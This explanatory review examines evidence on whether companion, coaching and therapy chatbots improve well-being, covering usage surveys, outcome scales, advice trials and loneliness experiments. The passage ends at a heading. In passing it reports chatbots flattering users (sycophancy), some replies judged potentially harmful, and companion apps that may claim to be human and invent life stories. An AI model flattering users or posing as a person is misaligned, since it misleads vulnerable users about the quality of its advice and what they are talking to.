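# Do AI Chatbots Used as Companions, Coaches and Therapists Improve Well-Being?

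## What are chatbot companions and coaches, and how can a benefit be measured?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Many people now use chatbots for personal matters as well as for information. Some talk to them when they are lonely, or ask them for advice about a marriage or a job. Others use them to work through exercises for anxiety, plan meals or track goals. Many say the chatbots help. To test whether they do, researchers measure well-being, meaning how well a person feels and functions, with standard questionnaires on mood, life satisfaction, loneliness and symptoms.

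ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, used substitution rules to imitate a human conversation partner, as *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* recounts. Later rule-based chatbots also follow a script that someone wrote in advance. Most current chatbots instead run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes its replies word by word. Because its replies are not scripted, an LLM can respond to anything a user types, but it can also produce a reply that no clinician would have approved. A trial of a scripted chatbot tests something close to a fixed treatment, whereas a product built on an LLM may behave differently after its next update than it did when tested.

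Chatbots also differ in purpose. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose assistants. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or a character on Character.AI, is designed to act as a friend or partner. Therapy chatbots deliver psychological treatment or exercises, often from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. An AI coach helps a user set and pursue goals in work, life, diet or exercise.

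These categories overlap, both in how the products are designed and in how people use them. In late 2021, for example, Replika combined an LLM with scripted conversation paths, and clinical psychologists had written some of the scripts for therapeutic exchanges, according to *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024). Its makers were not selling therapy as a key service at the time, but many users treated it as a therapist.

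### How many people use chatbots for support

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 census-representative British adults at the start of a month-long trial. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users went to a general-purpose assistant (68%), and only 5% used a product designed for companionship. All the participants had agreed to talk to an AI every weekday for a month, so they may have been more likely than other adults to have already used AI in this way.

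The figures for American adults are lower. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, in which one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. In the same survey, 4% said they used them for companionship and 20% for diet and fitness information, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults at almost the same time and found that 16% had sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year. About 9% had talked through personal concerns with it as they might with a companion.

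Younger people do this more. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice by November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier (RAND, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots*, 2026). Nearly two-thirds of these users had told nobody. McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 13- to 17-year-olds in autumn 2025 and found that a smaller share, 12%, had used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

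Some surveys give far higher numbers. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues) found that 35.2% of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 used AI for mental health support at least once in a typical week. *More than 60% people use AI for mental health support* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) describes a survey for the insurer AXA in which 63% of 19,000 adults in 18 countries had used AI for questions related to mental health. Wording and sampling probably explain much of the gap. A single query about sleep can count as a question related to mental health. Ueda and colleagues recruited from a commercial online panel and warn against reading their percentages as national estimates. Pew and KFF drew their respondents largely at random, so 10% to 16% is the safer range for American adults.

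The percentage also depends on who is counted. On 16 November 2026, Gawel (2026) reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* on a study of people who already used generative AI, a narrower group than the public. The underlying paper, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, covers 584 adult users, all of them in Israel according to Avi Blizovsky (2026) on the science site Hayadan. Of these, 29.3% had turned to AI for emotional support or coping advice. The share was 47.0% among users in severe distress, and distress predicted this use better than anything else the researchers measured.

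Ueda and colleagues found the same pattern in the United States. Respondents who screened positive for moderate to severe depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for support, and those with suicidal thoughts had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users. Access to care also plays a part. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. So people who use chatbots for support are worse off on average before they begin. Simply comparing users with non-users will therefore show more depression among users, but it cannot show whether the chatbot did any harm.

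### What users say they gain

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examined discussions on the forum site Reddit, where people who confide in chatbots mention that the chatbot is always available and does not judge them, and that they can stay anonymous and are not burdening anybody. *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* found four kinds of support in app reviews and written answers from Replika users: company, emotional comfort, help in appraising a situation, and information.

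Maples and colleagues collected the largest set of such reports by surveying 1,006 students who used Replika, which then ran on a model from the GPT-3 generation. On a standard scale, 90% of the students were lonely, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. The researchers read the students' written answers and sorted the benefits they found.

- About half (501 students) described Replika as a friend or companion, often with less anxiety and a feeling of support.
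- 18.1% described something like therapy.
- 23.6% described changes in how they acted or thought, such as handling stress in a relationship better.
- 3%, or 30 students, wrote without any prompting that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

Altogether 63.3% reported at least one of these benefits, and 36.7% reported none.

The thirty students' statements deserve to be taken seriously and are about as strong as testimony gets. But the study only accepted people who had used Replika for more than a month, so it excluded anyone who tried it for a week, found it useless or upsetting, and deleted it. The researchers cite this selection bias as a reason to hold off on conclusions. They also had no comparison group.

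Guingrich and Graziano (2023), in *Chatbots as social companions*, compared Replika users with non-users. They asked 82 regular users, recruited through Reddit, how the relationship had affected their lives, on a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). The average was 5.16 for social interactions and 4.84 for relationships with family and friends, though the most common answer to both was "neutral". They then asked 135 non-users to imagine having such a relationship, and most expected it to be harmful. This shows a difference in attitudes, but it is weak evidence about Replika's effects, because the users were judging their own choice and the non-users were guessing.

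The general public tends to guess the same way as non-users. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* reported that in a June 2026 Pew survey, 39% of American adults thought chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought they do more to help.

Users' own accounts are also mixed. Every Replika user in *Digital Companionship* (2025) said the chatbot had helped their mental health, and one woman credited it with helping her overcome years of struggling to leave the house because of a visible disability. But about a third of the participants also reported bad effects, including shame about the relationship.

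Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect but also easy to misread. In the study by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of young users called the advice somewhat or very helpful. RAND's researchers add that this high rating may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. This is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. KFF found that 85% of adult users were at least somewhat satisfied with answers on mental health, while in the AXA survey 45% were dissatisfied. If praise makes users rate a conversation highly, a high rating doesn't show that the advice was good. Even an honest rating measures only what the user thought of the conversation, and doesn't show how they are sleeping, working and feeling two months later.

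### Four questionnaires

Researchers measure benefits with validated scales, which are fixed sets of questions whose scores they have checked against clinical interviews or other established measures. Four of these scales appear often.

| Scale | What it measures | Scoring | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | Symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, including low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of self-harm | Nine items from 0 to 3; total 0 to 27 | Higher is worse; 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression |
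| GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) | Symptoms of anxiety over the past two weeks, such as worry that will not stop | Seven items from 0 to 3; total 0 to 21 | Higher is worse; 10 or more suggests at least moderate anxiety |
| WHO-5 (World Health Organization well-being index) | Good states over the past two weeks, such as feeling cheerful, calm or rested | Five items from 0 to 5; researchers multiply the total by 4 to get 0 to 100 | Higher is better |
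| UCLA Loneliness Scale (University of California, Los Angeles) | How often a person feels alone, left out or without close ties | 20 items in the full version; total 0 to 60 or 20 to 80, depending on the edition | Higher is lonelier |

These are still self-reports, and none of them is a diagnosis. But respondents answer the same questions about their present state each time, without having to work out what caused it, as they would if asked "did it help?" The scales also measure different things. A person can feel less lonely and remain just as depressed, or have fewer symptoms without enjoying life more, so a claim that a chatbot "improves well-being" is incomplete without the name of the scale.

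### From a lower score to an effect

If a group of chatbot users scores better on the PHQ-9 than it did two months ago, that is weaker evidence of a benefit than it looks. In an example with **invented numbers**, chatbot users start at an average of 14 points and end at 10, while a second group, on a waiting list for the chatbot, starts at 14 and ends at 12. The standard deviation (roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average) is 5 points.

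The company that makes the chatbot could truthfully advertise that its users improved by 4 points, but people without the chatbot also improved by 2. The effect of the chatbot is the difference between the two groups' final scores, 12 − 10 = 2 points. Dividing this by the spread gives the effect size, d = 2/5 = 0.4. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so 0.4 is a little below medium. (Some papers report g, which is d with a correction for small samples.) An effect of 0.4 means that the average chatbot user ends up better off than about 66% of the people on the waiting list, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. Dividing the full 4 points by 5 would give 0.8, which makes the effect look large because it includes the improvement that happened without the chatbot.

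People on a waiting list get better partly because of regression to the mean. Mood goes up and down, and people tend to download a support app or answer an advertisement for a depression study in a bad week. Many trials also admit only people whose symptoms score above a cut-off on the day they are screened. Their next score will on average be closer to their usual level, whatever they do in between. Many episodes of depression also lift with time, as exams end or people make new friends. A user who improves for either reason really does feel better, and will probably credit the chatbot.

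A comparison group removes this problem only if the groups are alike at the start, and people who choose to use a chatbot differ from people who do not. They may be more distressed, as the usage surveys suggest, more hopeful about technology, or more determined to improve their lives. A randomised controlled trial deals with this self-selection by assigning people to conditions by chance, which spreads such traits about equally across the groups if the trial is large enough. Self-selection can return when people drop out, because those who find the chatbot annoying tend to leave first. Careful researchers therefore analyse everyone they assigned, including those who quit.

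The size of a chatbot's measured benefit depends heavily on what the comparison group does during the trial. People in a waitlist group know they will receive nothing until the study ends, and some may put off seeking other help because the chatbot is coming. People in the chatbot group know they are getting the treatment and have had weeks of attention, and many want to please the researchers by reporting progress. All of this widens the gap between the groups, even if nothing specific to the chatbot helped. A result against a waitlist is therefore best read as the combined effect of the chatbot, attention and expectation, compared with waiting.

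An active control is a stricter test because the comparison group does something that takes similar effort, such as filling in a workbook or keeping a diary. Suppose the invented trial had a third group, which kept a diary and whose average score fell from 14 to 11. Compared with the diary, the chatbot's effect is 1 point, or d = 0.2, which is half its effect compared with the waiting list, even though the chatbot users' scores are the same. Two trials of the same product can therefore correctly report different effects if they use different comparison groups.

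Comparing a chatbot with another potentially helpful activity can make its benefits look less impressive. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* describes an experiment in which 52 people spent one period in friendly conversation with an AI and another writing a journal. Their self-esteem was slightly higher after journaling (d = 0.29), and the other measures of well-being showed no significant difference. The self-esteem result barely reached statistical significance, and a second analysis by the researchers found the data about equally compatible with no difference, so the experiment is not good evidence that journaling works better than a chatbot. But without the journaling period, it could not have shown whether any apparent benefit of the conversations was greater than that of another activity.

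Replika users reported benefits in a survey by Guingrich and Graziano, who later ran a trial of the same product. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, measured on the UCLA scale, or in social health. Both findings could be right, because the people surveyed had sought Replika out and kept using it, while those in the trial were doing a paid task for three weeks. A benefit limited to keen users could appear in the survey but not in the trial. But self-selection and a wish to defend one's own choice would also produce these results, and the survey cannot rule them out.

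The timing of a measurement also matters. A pleasant conversation can lift a person's mood for an hour, as a film or a walk can. A questionnaire at the end of the chat will capture that lift, but a PHQ-9 a month later may show no trace of it. In experiments described by Stanford Social Innovation Review, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that companion chatbots reduce momentary loneliness over a day and over a week. Those results don't show whether the benefit lasts longer. To find out, researchers need a follow-up, which means measuring both the chatbot group and the comparison group again weeks or months after the programme ends. Waitlist trials often can't do this because the waiting group gets the chatbot at the end, which leaves no comparison group for the follow-up.

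Finally, some trials test whether a chatbot is about as good as an existing treatment, which may be the more useful question if the chatbot is cheaper or easier to get. Finding no significant difference in an ordinary trial does not show this, because small trials often fail to detect a real difference. A noninferiority trial instead sets a margin in advance, the largest shortfall that the researchers would accept. The whole confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well, has to stay within that margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points on the PHQ-9, and in another invented trial the chatbot users end 1 point worse than patients who saw a therapist. If the interval runs from 0.3 points better to 2.3 points worse, the trial has failed to show noninferiority. If a larger trial narrows it to between 0.2 and 1.8 points worse, the chatbot counts as noninferior,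 even though it is quite clearly a little worse than the therapist.

Matching an established treatment shows that a chatbot helps only if the treatment worked for the patients in that trial. Including a third group that gets no treatment lets researchers check this. For example, The Jerusalem Post reported on a study of a chatbot called Kai in which almost 1,000 Israeli students with emotional distress, anxiety or depression had group therapy with psychologists, got access to Kai, or waited without treatment.

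## Does asking an assistant for personal advice improve well-being?

Most people who turn to AI for support use a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, which was not designed as a treatment. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a large randomised controlled trial of advice from such an assistant, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. About three quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. But two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being had improved no more than that of people who had talked to the same model about their hobbies.

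That is good evidence that talking to GPT-4o about a problem has no lasting advantage over talking to it about something pleasant. The trial doesn't show whether people are better off with an assistant than without one, because everyone in it used one.

### A 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o

In July 2025 the researchers recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample broadly matched the census. The researchers excluded seven people who seemed to be using another AI to write their messages, which left 2,302 in the analysis. Participants first filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being. They then chose a subject (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions that helped them settle on one problem to discuss.

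A random draw put each person into one of nine groups of roughly 250. Eight of the groups discussed their problem for 20 minutes with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The only planned difference between these eight groups was in the instructions that the model received behind the scenes. The researchers varied three things, each with two settings, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

- **Safety.** The model had either minimal safety instructions or a fuller set that drew on CBT and goal-setting.
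- **Actionability.** The instructions asked for either concrete steps or general advice.
- **Personalisation.** The model either did or did not see the participant's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem.

This design lets the researchers use data from everyone who asked for advice to test each setting. For example, they could study personalisation by comparing the four groups with it to the four without it.

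The ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest, and the model's only special instruction was to keep to that subject. All nine groups repeated the questionnaires right after the conversation and again two to three weeks later. About 95% of participants completed the follow-up. There was no sign that dropout differed between groups, so it is unlikely to explain the results.

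The participants did not use GPT-4o exactly as the public does, because a second, smaller model checked every reply before it appeared. If it flagged a reply as harmful, GPT-4o had to write another. The researchers had trained this checker on more than 6,000 examples graded by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors. They later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09% of all replies to be potentially harmful. Without the checker, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one. The fuller safety instructions made no detectable difference to this rate.

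The rate is reassuringly low but somewhat uncertain, because the experts often disagreed about which advice was harmful. The hand count would also leave out any harmful reply that the checker had missed.

### How many people followed the advice

At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Part of this gap may exist because the conversations about problems contained more advice to follow. Personalisation raised the share who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, or about one more person in every 25. None of the other instructions had a clear effect.

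People followed advice about serious problems nearly as often as advice about small ones. The rate was highest for moderately severe problems, but 62% of people who rated their problem as very severe still said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. The rate also stayed above 60% when the advice was high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Luettgau and colleagues find this worrying because it suggests that people do not become more cautious when a mistake would be more serious. The worry is reasonable, but most of the problems in the trial were fairly minor, and very few conversations produced advice in the highest-stakes category.

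Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. So were people whose chatbot flattered them more, although the researchers found this in an exploratory analysis after seeing no link with sycophancy overall. They did not randomly assign the amount of flattery, so the link may exist because some people both invite flattery and are more willing to act on advice.

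All these figures depend on what people said they had done. Someone who had already planned to see a doctor could truthfully report following the advice to see one. Others may have wanted to please the researchers, which would make the figures too high. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 140,000 prompts that 52 people had donated from their chatbot histories, and found that people were often unaware of how much they handed personal judgments and decisions to the chatbot. That could make self-reports too low.

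In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation, with real stakes, after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human ones, yet donations did not differ between the three conditions. This is another reason for caution, because people can find a chatbot convincing and still make much the same decision as people who never consulted one. It does not refute the 75.6%, though, since giving money away is quite unlike asking for help with one's own problem.

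### What happened to well-being

The participants had filled in about ten questionnaires, including two-question versions of the depression and anxiety scales, the WHO-5, and scales for sleep, physical symptoms, social life, work and current mood. The researchers used factor analysis to combine each person's scores into a single number that reflects what the scores have in common. They then calculated how much each person's number had changed since before the conversation and compared the average changes.

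| Comparison | Straight after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice compared with hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalised advice compared with hobbies | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| People who followed personal advice compared with those who did not | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| People who followed hobby advice compared with those who did not | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

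The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, and those that include zero are compatible with no difference. Straight after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem were slightly worse off than the hobby group, but the gap had closed by the follow-up. The second interval is narrow, so any lasting advantage of discussing a problem over discussing a hobby was probably no more than 0.04. Scores of this kind usually have a spread of about 1, so even an advantage of 0.04 would be much less than a small effect.

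The figure of −0.09 compares the advice group with the hobby group, so it does not show that asking for advice made people feel worse than before. If, to use invented numbers, the hobby group's score rose by 0.20 and the advice group's by 0.11, the difference would be −0.09 even though both groups felt better than at the start. The researchers describe a pattern like this, in which well-being rose briefly after the conversations and was roughly back to its starting level by the follow-up. The abstract's statement that advice "temporarily reduced well-being" is therefore true only in comparison with the hobby group. Talking about a problem at work for 20 minutes is probably less cheering than talking about gardening, whether the listener is a chatbot or a person.

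Personalisation helped a little. At the follow-up, people whose chatbot had seen their personal details scored 0.05 higher than people whose chatbot had not. But they scored only as high as the hobby group, so the researchers think personalisation offset a small harm from discussing a problem rather than producing a real gain.

The researchers also counted the people who got clearly worse, since averages can hide harm to a minority. On the short depression and anxiety scales, about 6% to 8% of participants in each condition either moved into the range that suggests a clinical problem or had symptoms that reliably worsened. Some people will get worse over any three weeks, and the rates were very similar in the advice and hobby groups, so these figures do not suggest that the advice did harm. But with only about 250 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a serious harm that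 affects one user in a thousand.

### Why the followers' better scores don't show that the advice worked

People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, and the difference remained at follow-up. They also gave the advice a rating about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better. Taken alone, this looks like evidence that following the advice helps.

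The hobby group's results make that reading doubtful. Its members also got suggestions, since GPT-4o tends to offer advice on any subject. Those who followed the suggestions improved more than those who did not, and the difference was at least as large as in the personal-advice group (0.17 against 0.11 at the follow-up). They also rated the advice about one point more helpful. If good advice about a marriage or a career were causing the improvement, acting on it should improve well-being more than acting on a tip about photography.

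A more likely explanation is self-selection, since people with the energy to try a suggestion may be about to have a better few weeks anyway. People who want to please the researchers could also report both following the advice and feeling well. Acting on almost any sensible suggestion may also do people good. The trial can't separate these explanations because the researchers could randomly assign people to conversations but not to following the advice.

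### The same result with two more models

GPT-4o was already over a year old when the trial took place, so the researchers expanded the trial. Yamashita (2026), on the Japanese news site ITmedia, reports that the new version covers 6,474 British adults and adds Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Between 74.6% and 79.3% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% in the hobby group. The advice groups were again slightly worse off right after the conversation and no different two to three weeks later.

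The pattern held for all three models, according to the Japanese site Pahoo (2026), which summarises the paper's revision of 26 August 2026. People followed advice about health most often (70.9%), then relationships (64.5%) and work (61.4%). Before filtering, 0.33% of replies were potentially harmful, and without filtering 73 people (1.13%) would have seen at least one.

So the result is not specific to GPT-4o. But the same team ran the larger trial with the same 20-minute design, so any weakness in that design would affect both trials.

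### What the comparison with hobbies leaves out

Every group in the original trial talked to an AI, so the trial could not show whether people should stop, as the *Popular Science* headline *Stop asking AI for life advice* told them to. Well-being returned to roughly its starting level, which suggests that neither kind of conversation had much lasting effect, but this is uncertain without an untreated group.

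The hobby conversations were a demanding active control because they may also have improved well-being. They were friendly, concerned something the person enjoyed, and often ended with a suggestion to do more of it.

Participants also spent little time with the chatbot. Few people would expect one 20-minute talk with a friend to change their answers to a questionnaire about sleep three weeks later, and it is not obvious why a chatbot should do better. The trial had no group that took its problems to a friend or a professional. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compares the advice from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the top replies on Reddit, but this cannot show which source improves well-being more, because advice can read well and still leave the person no better off.

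The questionnaires covered symptoms, mood and satisfaction, but the researchers do not list any measure of whether the original problem had been solved. If GPT-4o helped someone write a difficult email to a landlord and they got their deposit back, most people would call that good advice, even if the person's well-being score stayed the same.

The participants were paid members of the public who had been told to bring a problem. People who turn to ChatGPT because they are desperate might gain more from it, or be at greater risk. The researchers chose a general sample and a single session partly for ethical reasons, and they warn against applying the results to vulnerable people or to months of heavy use.

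### Five days of advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the model had no personal information. For a second group, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

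Over the five days, participants in all three groups came to see the model as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take its advice than the unpersonalised group (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the profile). This seemed to be the opposite of personalisation's effect in the British trial, but the gap had narrowed considerably by the last day.

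Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model seems to know them before they have got to know it. That can't explain the result for the memory group, whose model had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers note in a footnote that both personalised models had extra instructions on how to personalise, and that the wording of these may have caused the difference. One of the two trials asked people straight after a conversation how ready they were to take the advice, while the other asked them weeks later whether they had followed it. Together, the trials give little reason to expect a large or dependable effect from personal details alone.

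The DeepMind trial had no broad measure of well-being. The closest was self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to handle things, and the personalised groups did no better on it than the unpersonalised one. People in the unpersonalised and memory groups also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. As in the British trial, everyone talked to an AI, so it is hard to be sure that the conversations caused this change.

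### Two weeks without an assistant

The closest thing to a comparison between using an assistant and not using one is an experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and enforced this with software that blocked more than thirty assistants.

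Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks, which is half the usual threshold for a small effect. This group also reported more in-person contact and social support. Stopping had no significant effect on mood or broader psychological well-being. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after the ban ended (0.16 standard deviations), though only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey.

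The researchers saw no sign that losing ChatGPT for two weeks made users feel worse, as it should have if ChatGPT were doing a great deal for their mood. But the experiment is only an indirect test of personal advice. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. A benefit from those few conversations could easily be too small to detect in the average. The participants also knew that they were giving up AI, and had agreed to do so for $40 a week, an offer that the people who depend on it most might well have refused.

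When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42.3% of the answers described little or no change and 41.5% described an improvement. In 7.7% of the answers, people mentioned turning to friends, family or colleagues for something they would otherwise have asked an AI. This suggests that an assistant might affect loneliness by replacing some conversations with other people, even when no one uses it for company.

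## Do companion chatbots reduce loneliness?

Talking to a companion chatbot makes people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In experiments, loneliness fell slightly over a 15-minute conversation, about as much as it did when people talked to a stranger. But in two randomised trials that lasted two and three weeks, a chatbot reduced people's general loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day or playing word games. Studies that followed people for a year found that those who used chatbots more for company tended to be lonelier or less happy. That doesn't show that chatbots caused the difference, because lonely people are also more likely to seek them out.

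### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Most of the evidence for a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In April 2023, the researchers had online workers spend 15 minutes on one of several activities. Some chatted with "Jessie", a friendly companion that the researchers had built on a GPT-3 model. Others chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Another group chatted with Jessie after being told she was a person, and the researchers analysed only the 37% who believed it. Everyone rated how lonely they felt at that moment, before and after the activity, on a short version of the UCLA scale scored out of 100.

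| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Size of the fall (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot that people took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 (a rise) |

These effect sizes measure changes within each group, not differences between groups. The chatbot did about as well as the human stranger, but with around 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. A stranger who is also doing a paid task is a fairly weak comparison, too. The advantage over YouTube is less certain, because loneliness also fell among the 37 people who watched videos, by an amount that narrowly missed statistical significance. Sitting alone for 15 minutes without a phone made people lonelier,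 so almost any activity would have looked good by comparison.

About half of the 601 people recruited failed a comprehension check, and the researchers excluded them. This is less concerning than it would normally be, because most of them had misunderstood a confusingly worded question and the results held when the researchers included everyone.

### Feeling heard

A later experiment gives a better idea of why the conversations helped. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The first had instructions to be a caring companion. The second was a formal assistant that helped with any subject but offered no emotional response. The third helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

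Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the restricted chatbot. The companion's advantage was d = 0.50 over the restricted chatbot and d = 0.38 over the assistant. The comparison with the assistant is more informative, since few people would enjoy spending 15 minutes with a chatbot that discusses only grammar and arithmetic. Because all three used the same model, the difference must come from the chatbot's manner and presentation.

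People also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, meaning that it seemed to understand them and respond with care. The averages were 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the restricted chatbot. In the researchers' analysis, feeling heard explained more of the fall in loneliness than how competent the chatbot seemed. This is plausible, but people gave these ratings after the conversation, so those who already felt better may have rated the chatbot more generously.

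Participants could also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, especially since they answered the same loneliness questions twice. In a final experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the conversation. The companion group was still less lonely than the group with the restricted chatbot (25.6 against 36.9, d = 0.40). So the benefit does not depend on asking twice, although participants could still have guessed the study's purpose.

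### A week of conversations

The same team tested whether the relief lasts by having people talk to a GPT-4 version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day over a week. This version remembered earlier conversations. A control group only reported their loneliness, once a day. The main analysis covered the 314 chatbot users and 362 controls who completed all seven days.

Loneliness fell during the conversations on every day of the week, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average (d = 0.20). Most of that relief must have worn off before the next conversation. If people had kept even half of each day's 6-point fall, they would have been about 20 points less lonely by the end of the week, but their scores fell far more slowly than that. Over the week, loneliness fell at a similar rate in the control group.

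The users' scores straight after a conversation were significantly lower than the control group's on four of the seven days. On the other three days the difference was smaller (d = 0.11 to 0.14) and not significant. These comparisons show that people felt better just after talking to Jessie, but not whether they were less lonely the next morning. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, similarly describes the result as "acute rather than durable relief" that does not accumulate.

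### A chatbot, a fellow student or one sentence a day

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether daily conversations reduce loneliness more generally. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Students in one group each texted another first-semester student, those in the second chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and those in the third wrote a single sentence in a journal. The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and again on day 15, so the results did not depend on how they felt just after a chat.

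The university and Li's (2025) thesis on the trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, both give a sample of 296 students, or about 99 in each group. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives 300, which seems to be rounded.

404 Media reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted each other and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups. Sam, the chatbot, which ran on the small model GPT-4o mini, improved negative mood more than journaling did. A trial with groups of this size could have missed a small effect of the chatbot on loneliness, but the nearly identical falls in the chatbot and journal groups don't suggest one. The students sent Sam eight to ten messages a day, which takes far more effort than writing one sentence in a journal, so one might have expected the attention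 alone to reduce loneliness more than journaling did.

Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the researchers analysed the conversations and found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth doesn't seem to explain the result. The students, however, expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. This fits the data, but the trial didn't test it because the researchers did not vary the students' chances to give support.

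Another, simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. Fisher reports in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that 37% of the students with a human partner had exchanged contact details by the end of the trial. Unlike Sam, a student can also invite someone to a study group. The trial is therefore a good guide for a university deciding whether to pair up its new students or give them a chatbot. It is less useful for deciding what a lonely person should do at night when nobody else is awake.

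De Freitas raises two objections to the trial. First, the paired students had met briefly in person before they started texting. This could explain part of their advantage over the chatbot group, but not why Sam did no better than a journal. Second, he says it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li has since told Hepburn, in the interview *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that the team built in a memory so that students could pick up where they had left off.

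Two other limits matter more. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, so the trial shows little about people who are. Sam was also more restrained than many commercial companions. Fisher notes that it was instructed that it was not a human peer and should not press students to reveal personal things, whereas a companion app may claim to be real and invent a life story.

### Trials with Replika

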